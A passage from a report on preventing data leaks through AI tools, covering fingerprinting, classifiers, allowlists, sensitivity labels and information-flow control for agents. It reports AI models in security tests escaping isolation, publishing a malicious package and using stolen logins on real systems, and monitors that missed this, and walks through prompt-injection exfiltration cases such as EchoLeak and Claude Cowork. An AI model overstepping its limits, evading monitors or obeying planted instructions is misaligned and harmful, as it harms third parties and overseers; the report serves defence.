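| Whole note, unaltered | 20 of 20 (100%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
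| First 12 words | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Every fifth word changed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0 of 18 (0%) |
| Full rewording | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 18 (0%) |

Changing every fifth word leaves no five-word sequence intact, because any five consecutive words include a changed one. More generally, changing every *n*th word of a long document leaves about 1 − *k*/*n* of its *k*-word sequences intact, as long as *k* is no greater than *n*. Shorter sequences therefore withstand more editing, but they also occur more often in unrelated text, as "last year" does in thousands of harmless messages.

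The threshold matters as much as the length of the sequences. With three-word sequences, a threshold of 50% would catch the excerpt but not the version with changed words, while a threshold of 30% would catch both. No threshold would catch the full rewording, because it shares no sequences with the original.

A threshold based on the share of a document that appears in a message works badly for long documents. If an employee copies 100 words from a 100,000-word report, only about 0.1% of the report's sequences appear in the message. The tool could instead calculate the share of the message that comes from the report, but that share is also small if the excerpt is in a long email. Counting matching sequences avoids both problems, though the threshold must be high enough to exclude stock phrases.

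Microsoft's version of fingerprinting is meant for standard forms. An administrator uploads a blank form with at least 256 characters of text, and the tool looks for filled-in copies. The administrator chooses how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%. The tool also has an exact setting, which misses a file that has been changed even slightly.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leaks*, tested how well fingerprints withstand changes. They treated 50 emails from the energy company Enron as confidential and compared their eight-character sequences with those in outgoing traffic. The blogging software WordPress replaces every space with a plus sign when it sends text, which changed most of the sequences because most included a space. This alone reduced the share of leaks detected to 63.8%. The method also had a false positive rate of 8.9%.

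Another weakness is that fingerprints usually ignore order. The string "abcdefg" contains five three-character sequences, and a text in which "efg", "cde" and "abc" appear far apart matches three of them by coincidence. Shu and colleagues therefore tried alignment, which biologists use to compare genes. It lines up two texts in order, adds points for matches and subtracts them for gaps and differences.

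Alignment detected all the WordPress leaks with a false positive rate of 0.8%. When Shu and colleagues randomly changed one character in eight, it still detected over 80% of leaks at a threshold where the ordinary fingerprint detected none. But alignment compares characters rather than meanings, so it would probably miss a full rewording. The researchers designed it for accidental leaks and describe detecting malicious ones as an open problem.

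### Classifiers for confidential text

A trained classifier doesn't need an exact copy of the protected text. Microsoft lets companies use such classifiers on prompts and replies. Cloudflare sorts prompts into topics, including one for customer data that covers customers' names, projects and business activities. The classifier might label the reworded Heron note as customer data, but the label wouldn't show whether this particular project is confidential.

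Cloudflare uses several models because each has different strengths. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, looks for personal data with patterns and a model trained to recognise names. The language model Llama 3 70B handles a wider range of topics, but a prompt can mislead it. Cloudflare's example is a prompt that contains a customer's home address followed by a claim that this is not personal data. If a model fails to follow its instructions, the system may use the topic it assigned to similar earlier prompts.

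A company can also set rules that depend on both the topic and the employee's role. In another of Cloudflare's examples, only human resources staff may ask an AI tool for certain personal details. This reduces false positives without requiring a more accurate classifier, but an authorised employee can still leak the answer.

### Measured accuracy

Cloudflare says its combination of models finds more without losing precision, but it publishes no error rates. Independent tests mostly cover personal data, and results vary greatly even for the same tool.

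Yashwant and colleagues tested four designs on 100 invented résumés containing 900 items of personal data. Patterns, combined with a rule that removed the applicant's known name, found 800 of the items and typically took 0.2 milliseconds per résumé. Presidio, with added patterns for addresses, postcodes and birth dates, found all 900 in about 38 milliseconds, still far less than the nine seconds a language model typically took to respond.

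But the résumés were an easy test. They were in English and had the same layout, and all 100 items the patterns missed were names of referees from a list of only five. The researchers also had to add a list of exceptions to stop the name detector from treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

Presidio did far worse in *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), whose test covered 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. On a sample of 1,000 synthetic texts, Presidio found 23% of the items written out in full and 2% of those written only in part, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. It found 7% of the most sensitive items, which included medical information and criminal offences. Its scores were low partly because it has no built-in way to recognise some of these types of data.

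General-purpose language models performed much better. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Detecting partial items matters for leak prevention because employees often shorten names and numbers without meaning to hide anything. But even Claude, the best of the five detectors, had an overall F1 score of only 0.64.

False positives can be a bigger problem than misses in text full of numbers. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio found about 75% of the personal data in tutoring conversations, but only about 25% of its flags were correct. Language models given the mathematical context found about as much, with up to 90% fewer false positives. An accountancy firm might have similar trouble with Presidio, because its staff also write about numbers.

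*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a smaller model built for this task, found 62.7% of the personal data in 100 synthetic examples and that 61.9% of its flags were correct. Dates caused nearly half of the false positives. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio also wrongly flagged many dates in medical and legal texts and often missed locations, though it detected email addresses perfectly.

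Detecting names and numbers also doesn't remove everything the surrounding text reveals. In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) tested a system that replaces sensitive phrases with placeholders before an AI agent receives them. In one set of 300 documents, 7.4% of the sensitive values remained exposed. In a separate check, human readers could still infer 24% to 53% of the facts the system was supposed to hide. A language model used as a judge hardly agreed with the human readers, so a company can't rely on one to check for remaining hints.

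Evidence about business secrets is scarcer, because companies rarely publish theirs for researchers to test. In 2011, Hart, Manadhata and Johnson made an early attempt to train DLP classifiers on confidential text. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016) objects that they and other researchers built their test documents from public sources, so the results may not carry over to real secrets. The objection is weaker for Hart and colleagues, who used leaked documents, but a classifier that detects another organisation's leaked documents may miss a note about Project Heron.

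### Disguised and encrypted data

Re-encoding, fragmentation and paraphrase affect DLP much as they affect filters on language models. Base64 changes every word sequence in the client note, and an exact match fails if the card number is split across two messages. Normalisation and longer memory help DLP for the same reasons they help language model filters, and have the same drawbacks.

Encrypted text is harder to inspect, because a tool without the key can't read it. If an employee puts the Heron note in a password-protected file, Microsoft's fingerprinting doesn't detect it. The company could block all encrypted attachments, but that would also stop the payroll department from sending salary data in encrypted form. Fingerprinting also misses files that contain only images, such as a screenshot of the note. Tools on the company's computers can't inspect a photograph of the screen taken with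 a private phone.

Rewording a document used to take longer than encrypting it. An employee had to rewrite a 50-page report by hand to disguise it, which could take days. An AI tool can now reword or translate the report in minutes and a short note in seconds, so even an employee with little time or skill can evade fingerprint matching.

If an employee uses an outside AI tool to summarise or translate a confidential note, the original text has to leave the company first, so a DLP tool that checks prompts can detect it once before it is altered. That opportunity is lost if the employer has approved an AI assistant for confidential work. The employee can paste the note there, ask for a summary in Spanish and email the result to a private address. Detecting the content in the email would then require a classifier that recognises it in its new form. The employee may not intend to evade anything,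 since summarising and translating are ordinary uses of such an assistant.

### Careless and deliberate leaks

These weaknesses matter less if most people who leak data don't try to disguise it. The best broad evidence is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Outside attackers caused most of them. Mistakes accounted for 1,750, and misuse of access, nearly always by employees, for 766.

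Not all of the misuse was malicious. Verizon gives convenience as a motive in 60% of these breaches and money in 33%. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Convenience and mistakes together account for about 2,200 breaches with no apparent intent to harm, compared with about 250 for money. The split is approximate because Verizon may know the motive in relatively few cases; it identified the employee's type of job in only 89 of the misuse breaches.

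Fingerprinting or exact matching is likely to catch a file that an employee sends home unaltered. A warning may be enough to stop the employee, who might not have realised that the file was confidential. But someone stealing client data for a new job can override the warning or disguise the file.

Verizon found that 45% of employees used AI regularly on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Its DLP data includes 858,440 events in which employees sent data to AI tools against company policy. Source code was by far the most common type of data, followed by images. Research and technical documents made up 3.2%.

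These events show that inspection detects many ordinary leaks, but they omit the leaks it missed, and some may be false alarms. The breach figures also omit thefts that companies never discovered. Deliberate leaks are probably more common than the figures suggest, since the people responsible have a reason to hide them.

Companies can look for deliberate leaks without relying on the wording of messages. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of employees with access to sensitive data when they resign or lose their jobs, and says this check has uncovered numerous breaches. A reviewer might notice that someone downloaded the whole client database in their last week, even if the files were encrypted when they left the company.

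Content inspection can't prevent all careless leaks either. The most common mistakes in Verizon's data were sending data to the wrong recipient, setting up systems without proper access controls, and losing devices or documents. Checking outgoing messages does nothing about a lost laptop. It may also miss a misdirected email, because the Heron note contains the same words whether it goes to the right client or to one with a similar name.

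## Destination controls

A destination control allows or blocks data based on where it is going. Suppose the employer in the Heron example approves one AI service and blocks all others. An employee who pastes the Heron record into an unapproved chatbot gets an error page. The employee gets the same page after encoding the record in base64, sending only half the card number or describing the project as a long-legged grey bird, because the control doesn't examine the text.

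For the same reason, the control blocks or allows harmless text and leaks alike. In the earlier example of a million messages to a chat service, blocking the service would stop all 100 leaks along with the 999,900 harmless messages, and approving it would let everything through. The employer therefore needs good reasons to trust each approved destination. To evade the control, someone has to find a route it doesn't cover or an approved destination that passes data on.

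### The confinement problem

The idea dates back at least to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. Such a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a malfunction, which produces wrong results.

Lampson listed several ways the data could get out. The program could write it to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services, or in how heavily it uses the computer, which another program can measure. Even a bill with a tightly restricted format might carry a few bits or tens of bits. At ten bits per bill, the Heron card number would take five bills.

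The simplest way to stop a program from leaking data is total isolation, which forbids it to call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical and proposed a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call another program that is either confined too or trusted by the customer not to leak. An approved website is like the trusted program, so the employer has to trust it not to pass the data to outsiders.

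Lampson called channels such as the load on the computer "covert" because nobody intended them to carry information. According to course slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that files and bills could be closed off with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson's lower-overhead alternative was to limit how much data a covert channel can carry.

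*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the American standards agency NIST's catalogue for federal systems, includes both content inspection and destination control. The table summarises the most relevant entries.

| Entry | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Control where information travels, based on the information, its path or both |
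| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitor and control connections at the system's edge and at key points inside |
| SC-7(5) | Block all network traffic except approved exceptions |
| SC-7(7) | Stop remote devices from using an uncontrolled connection alongside the company's |
| SC-7(8) | Send chosen traffic through proxy servers that check who is using them |
| SC-7(10) | Prevent data from being taken out, and test this at set intervals |
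| SC-7(18) | Keep the system secure if a device that guards its edge fails |

### From blocked sites to approved accounts

The coarsest destination control is a list of blocked sites. It is easy to introduce, but a new chatbot stays available until someone adds it to the list. An allowlist blocks every site by default, including new ones, as SC-7(5) requires, and opens only those someone has approved.

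Both kinds of list usually identify sites by name, so if an employer allows ChatGPT's site, an employee can use it through the company's account or a personal one. The employer may have a contract that covers its own account, but it has no control over the personal one.

Account restriction lets a company allow some accounts on an AI service and block others. The company sends its web traffic through a proxy, a server that relays requests, and the proxy adds a line called a header to each request for the service. The header lists the permitted accounts, and the service refuses all others. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a version for Claude that accepts up to 500 organisations and covers the website, the apps and the keys that programs use to connect. Anthropic tells companies to have the proxy overwrite any such header already in a request,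 so that users can't supply their own list.

ChatGPT has a similar feature, but people can also use it without logging in, so OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells companies to block the addresses for logged-out use separately. Microsoft's documentation page *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) lists headers for ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub, so one proxy can restrict accounts on all three.

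The header is part of the encrypted request, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add it. This gives the company access to everything its staff send to the service. Decryption also causes problems with ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps, which accept only certain security certificates. The company can install its own certificates on the devices it manages, or it can block the apps, though blocking them also prevents anyone from using the company's account in them.

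OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes a restriction in the opposite direction, in which a company's ChatGPT workspace rejects requests from outside approved networks, even if the user has a valid login. This helps protect stored chats from someone with a stolen password, but it doesn't stop an employee from sending the Heron record to a personal account.

### Network access for AI agents

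An agent that can run programs can open network connections that its user never asked for, so providers let customers restrict its network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of the coding agent Codex has no internet access by default while it works. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases. A setup program first downloads the software the task needs, using the network and any passwords or keys. The system then removes those secrets and starts the agent offline.

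Network access is also off by default when Codex runs on a customer's own computer. OpenAI says a customer who turns it on can send traffic, including traffic from programs that the agent's commands start, through a proxy that applies a list of allowed and blocked sites. Company administrators can also limit the sites that custom versions of ChatGPT may contact through "actions", which connect these versions to outside services.

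For cloud Codex, the customer can also limit the agent to request types meant for retrieving information, which blocks ordinary uploads. But the agent can still send data in the address of the page it requests. If it requests a page called "4111111111111111" from an outsider's site, the site's owner receives the Heron card number even if no such page exists. Restricting request types therefore works only in combination with a good list of allowed sites.

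Data can leak even before an agent connects to a site. The computer first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), and this query can reach a server that the site's owner controls, revealing any confidential data in the domain name. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes such a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, CVE-2025-55284, which Anthropic fixed in June 2025. Planted instructions could make the agent run commands without the user's approval and send secrets out through DNS queries. A proxy that checks only web requests would miss these queries, and NIST notes that flow control applies to DNS traffic too.

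### Links, images and EchoLeak

A chat assistant with no network access can still leak data through the user's browser. If a reply contains an image from another site, the browser automatically loads it and sends that site the image's address, which can contain data. Providers therefore remove outside links from replies or restrict which sites the browser can load images from.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how both limits failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal internal data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email to answer it, instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential data into an image address.

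| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classifier for planted instructions | The email read like an ordinary business request to a person |
| Removal of outside links | The filter recognised one way of writing a link but not another |
| List of sites allowed to supply images | An allowed Microsoft Teams address would fetch content from other sites |

The first two safeguards failed because they depended on how the text was written. The third failed even though the browser contacted only an allowed address, because the Teams service then passed the request to the attacker's server. This broke Lampson's rule because the browser, though confined, called a service that was neither confined nor trustworthy. To prevent such leaks, an operator has to check what each allowed address can do as well as who owns it.

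Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes links of this kind and embedded images from outside content before processing it. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot in some situations, though Copilot may then miss a relevant email. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

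### Allowed sites that serve everyone

Data can leak through an allowed site that doesn't relay it, if outsiders also have accounts there. In October 2025, *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (Embrace The Red), examined a tool that lets Claude run code. By default, the tool could reach only a short list of sites, described as sources of software packages, but the first entry was the address programs use to connect to Anthropic's own service.

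Every Anthropic customer uses that address. Instructions planted in a document could make Claude upload a user's files there with an outsider's access key, which put them in the outsider's account. SecurityWeek reported a limit of 30 megabytes per file, enough for several hundred thousand copies of the Heron record. Anthropic at first dismissed Rehberger's report but later accepted it as a vulnerability, according to OODA Loop's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*.

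The weakness reappeared in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Two days after Cowork's release, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, demonstrated a leak by the same route. Willison (2026) notes in *14th January 2026* that Cowork had an allowlist to prevent such leaks, but Anthropic's address was on it. PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, but The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable, also leaked customer data. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic responded by updating Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated environment in which it runs, to restrict access to files.

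Account restriction could prevent this kind of leak, because Anthropic's version also checks access keys. But it works only if the company's proxy adds the header, and an agent running on the provider's servers may not send its requests through that proxy. The provider would then have to make sure the agent can connect only to the customer's own account.

Many sites that programmers need have the same weakness. PromptArmor warns that anyone with a free account can publish on npm, a public collection of software packages, so planted instructions could make an agent publish confidential data there. OpenAI offers a ready-made allowlist for Codex with about 70 entries, including npm and the code-sharing site GitHub. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* showed that this list was broad enough for an attacker to add the agent to a botnet, a network of computers under an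 attacker's remote control. An employer can reduce the risk by allowing only the few sites a task requires, or by copying the necessary packages to its own server.

### Personal devices and connections left open

A proxy controls only the traffic that passes through it, as Anthropic notes in its instructions for government customers. If an employee types the Heron record into a personal phone on a mobile network, the company's proxy never handles the request. A company laptop can also bypass the proxy if it sends some traffic directly to the internet instead of through the company's network. The company can prevent this on the laptop with settings that the employee can't change, but it can't do so on a phone it doesn't manage.

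Destination controls may also be missing where everyone believes they are in place. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments, built by an outside partner, connected to the internet.

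Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

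Nobody noticed the open connection for months. The earliest incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not start looking for incidents until July, after OpenAI reported a similar problem with its own models. It first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but missed the January one. Anthropic says checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

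Telling a model that it has no internet access is no substitute for cutting the connection. In a simulated test by Anthropic, the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The simulation may not predict behaviour on real systems, but even 30% is far too high for a company to rely on the model to avoid such actions.

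Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is plausible, because the models used an open connection and didn't have to break out. But correct settings aren't always enough. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

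Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes made after the first reports. Cybersecurity tests now run without internet access by default, and the only permitted outside connection is to the model. Testers must verify this before every evaluation and have the model look for ways out under close supervision. A classifier also monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and can stop the test. Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

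### The cost in lost services

An empty allowlist is the safest, but it prevents an agent from looking up current information or downloading a package that the setup phase left out. OpenAI warns that finding the right sites to allow may take "some trial and error". In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Codex with 'unrestricted internet access' are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user complained that Codex could reach only common software sites, even with the setting for unrestricted access. This is one user's account, but it illustrates how an allowlist can block legitimate work without the customer knowing why.

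Overly strict lists may also push employees to less controlled routes. Someone who can't use an AI tool on a work laptop can often use it on their own phone, where the employer can neither control destinations nor inspect content. Approving one good service is therefore likely to prevent some leaks that a complete ban would cause, though the employer then has to trust that service with whatever staff send it.

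### Evidence on effectiveness

Most of the public evidence comes from failures, because blocked connections are usually recorded only in logs. EchoLeak and the Cowork case show that particular allowlists had gaps, but they don't show how many other leaks those lists stopped.

The nearest thing to evidence that these controls work is Anthropic's review after the July incidents. Automated monitors searched the records of recent internal tests for cases where a model had escaped. In tests that used Anthropic's own isolation software, they found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. They also found configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a break-in on an outside system.

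This result is encouraging, since some of the tests involved models skilled at breaking into computers. However, the monitors may have missed cases, as Anthropic's first search did. In a separate check, monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The review also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many escapes or leaks the isolation prevented.

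A controlled experiment would give the same agents the same tasks and planted instructions under several network settings, such as open access, a broad allowlist, a short allowlist and no access. It would count completed tasks as well as leaks, because a setting could prevent leaks only by preventing the agents from working. The allowlist results would be the most informative, because an allowlist's safety depends on what every site on it can do. With no access, a leak over the network would require a flaw or a mistake in the isolation itself.

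An employer can run a simpler test, in line with NIST's advice to test for exfiltration. It could try to send the Heron record, which contains no real data, to an unapproved address from a browser, a phone app and an agent, then to a personal account on the approved AI service. It should also test whether the record can leave through an agent's DNS look-ups or through links or images in an assistant's replies. If the control ignores content, one unaltered copy per route is enough. The employer would need to repeat the test whenever the settings or the list of sites change, because a change may open a closed route by mistake.

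## Data classification and labels that follow the data

A destination control ignores content, so it treats the Heron record and a lunch invitation alike. Data classification adds labels, so a rule can treat the two differently without scanning their text. A person or a program labels the record "Confidential" once, and later rules act on that label. Some systems also copy the label to anything made from the record, such as a summary or a translation.

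### How a file gets its label

Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* describes the labels used in Office. A company defines its own labels and ranks them, for instance from Public through General and Confidential to Highly Confidential, and each file or email can have one. The label is stored in the file's metadata, the information kept alongside the text, so it stays with the file when someone moves it. Other companies' software can read the label and apply its own rules.

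The employee who writes the client note can choose the label by hand. The company can also set a default label for new files, or require authors to pick one before they save. Microsoft warns that both settings can lead to inaccurate labels if staff are untrained, and that labelling works noticeably less well with more than five main labels. By default, an employee who lowers a label has to give a reason, which administrators can read.

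Labelling can also be automatic. Microsoft offers the same detectors for this as for DLP, including patterns for card numbers and trained classifiers. Word and Outlook apply or suggest a label while the employee writes, and the employee can reject it. A separate service labels stored files without employee review, so administrators first run it in simulation to check what it would label. Microsoft (2026) is developing an AI grader to sort those simulated matches into true and false positives.

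Automatic labelling relies on content inspection, so it makes the same errors. A card detector that doesn't recognise "4111.1111.1111.1111" leaves the note unlabelled, and one that mistakes a parcel number for a card number labels a delivery query confidential. These errors last longer than a filter's, because a wrong label affects every later decision about the file. But the detector is less likely to meet text altered to evade it, because it reads the note when an employee saves it for ordinary work, before anyone has a reason to write the card number in base64 or replace "heron" with "long-legged grey bird".

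A new custom detector applies only to files created or changed later, unless the company runs an extra scan of older ones. The service for stored files labels at most 100,000 a day, so labelling ten million confidential files would take at least 100 days. When the service finds a card number in an email attachment, it labels the email but not the attachment, so a colleague who saves the attachment may have an unlabelled file.

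### Rules that act on the label

A label's name alone does not protect a file. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, tells administrators to check which rights a label grants and whether any rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot uses it, because Copilot can still be able to summarise a file labelled "Highly Confidential".

The strongest protection a label can apply is encryption, which allows only named people to open the client note, even after it has left the company. According to Microsoft, Copilot returns data from an encrypted file only if the user has the right to both view it and copy from it. The company can therefore prevent Copilot from returning data from the note by letting staff view it but not copy from it.

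A DLP rule can instead exclude all files with a certain label from Copilot's answers, and a mail system can refuse to send them outside the company. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) describes a label setting that stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a labeled file's content to the service Copilot uses to read it.

Microsoft documents gaps in the Copilot rule. An excluded file can still appear among an answer's citations, so a file called "Project Heron new card" would reveal the project's name. The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and it doesn't check the contents of files that a user uploads with a prompt. The rule once covered only files in Microsoft's cloud storage. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension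 to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere, and Microsoft (2026) listed the extension as launched by July.

### Denning's lattice

A summary of the client note is a new text, so a system that labels only files has no label for it until someone saves and labels it. Information-flow control instead computes the label of new data from the labels of the data it came from. Dorothy Denning published the standard model in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). *SPA* (2026) summarises the approach as giving every value a security class and allowing information to flow only where the order of the classes permits.

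The order is written ⊑, so "public ⊑ confidential" means that public data may flow to places cleared for confidential data. Any two labels also have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at least as high as both. If a program makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

With only two labels, the join of public and confidential is confidential.

A label can also be a list of people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the set of people on both lists, because nobody should learn from a combined text what they couldn't read in the originals. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the client note, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a budget, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of the two. A message may go out only if every recipient is on its list.

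Suppose an assistant reads a public press release and the confidential client note, then tries to email various texts to a journalist. An ordinary program, not the language model, tracks the labels and lets only public data go to outside addresses.

| What the assistant tries to send | What it came from | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press release | Press release | Public | Sent |
| A summary of both files | Both files | Confidential | Refused |
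| The summary in base64 | Summary | Confidential | Refused |
| The first half of the summary | Summary | Confidential | Refused |
| "The wading-bird client has a new card" | Summary | Confidential | Refused |
| "Thank you, speak on Tuesday", written after reading both files | Both files | Confidential | Refused |

The program doesn't examine the text, so it doesn't need to decode base64, join fragments or link "heron" to "wading bird". Each version keeps the label because it comes from confidential data. The last row is a false positive. The thank-you message reveals nothing, but the program labels it because the assistant had read the note before writing it.

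Copilot now applies a similar rule to files it creates. Microsoft says that new content drawn from several labelled files takes the highest-priority label among them. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested this with an invented acquisition called Project Atlas. Copilot turned a conversation based on Highly Confidential material into a Word report, which opened with the same label although Kusenberg had not asked for one. Drafts written inside Word had inherited labels since 2024, but files generated by Copilot itself began to do so only in July 2026.

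This helps with the earlier case of the Spanish summary emailed to a private address, because a DLP rule can block the email based on its label alone. But if inheritance fails and Copilot can't label a generated file, it notifies the user, who is supposed to fix the problem before sharing the file. When Copilot adds text to an existing document, Microsoft says the text isn't added if the document can't take the inherited label, for example because it is read-only.

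### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems published in 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, build information-flow control into AI agents, mainly to stop prompt injection. CaMeL came from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presented Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks both confidentiality and integrity (whether data comes from a trusted source). FIDES treats anything derived from an untrusted email as untrusted.

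Both systems build on a design that uses two language models. A planner chooses which tools to call but doesn't read untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but can't call tools. If a user asks FIDES to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it proceeds as follows:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted parts of the result in variables, which the planner can refer to by name but not read.
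2. The quarantined model reads the variables and writes a summary, which goes into another variable with its own label.
3. The planner asks to send that variable to the colleague, and a program checks the labels before anything leaves.

An instruction planted in an email can still corrupt the summary, but it can't make the planner write to someone else. CaMeL's planner has to plan without seeing what the tools return. FIDES can show the planner a variable's contents when the task requires it, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and the program blocks most actions with real consequences. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that CaMeL doesn't check data flows unless someone supplies policies.

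Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with 36 attacker goals. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o carried out 152 planted instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks with the checks on, but the researchers reclassified these by hand. One reason they gave for such corrections was that the policy allowed the action, such as sending a harmless message. The count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though some planted instructions may still have had an effect.

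The checks cost a lot of completed tasks. The table shows the share completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent about 84%. Some of the loss was intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names. Using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

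These results are better evidence about planted instructions than about leaks. FIDES hid data from its planner only when the data was untrusted, not when it was confidential. The researchers also marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack could use, so their labels were guaranteed to be correct, a guarantee that a company won't have.

### Systems from 2026

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss for CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the unprotected agent in the test acts without asking for approval. In real use, agents often ask a person to approve any action with consequences. An agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when an action would break the policy.

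Their own system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES with a planner that knows the policies and tries to avoid violating them. With the model o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, when approvals were available, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about 19 approvals across the whole set instead of 37. Fewer requests matter for security as well as convenience, because people who see too many start approving them without reading them.

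PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each task. But a user who only skims the email could also vouch for an instruction planted in it.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) focuses on confidentiality. Its system records which confidential records an agent has read and checks each outgoing message against that list, so it can stop paraphrases and coded references that a content classifier would miss. The paper criticises FIDES for leaving enforcement to the language model, but in the design by Costa and colleagues, the planning loop runs the policy check before every tool call. *SPA* extends flow control to agents that persist across requests, so a label can outlast the conversation in which it arose.

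### Data without a label

These controls depend on the data being labelled. An unlabelled client note passes every rule that looks for a "Confidential" label, and so does everything made from it. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans a control for January 2027 that would keep unlabelled sensitive files and emails out of answers from its Copilot Cowork. The control would rely on earlier classification to identify sensitive data, so it would miss anything that classification missed.

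Data can also lose its label. An Office label is stored in the file's metadata, so an employee who retypes a file's text into a web form, or photographs the screen with a personal phone, copies the words without the label. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because an authorised reader can see the text. If the file isn't encrypted, a program that can write to the metadata might change the label.

Pasting text into a prompt can have the same result in an agent that tracks labels. By default, FIDES treats the user's message as trusted and public, so if an employee pasted in the Heron record instead of having the agent open the labelled file, FIDES would let the record go to anyone. An operator could instead label all user input confidential, but the agent would then refuse to send outsiders even the messages that employees dictate to it.

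### Labels that spread

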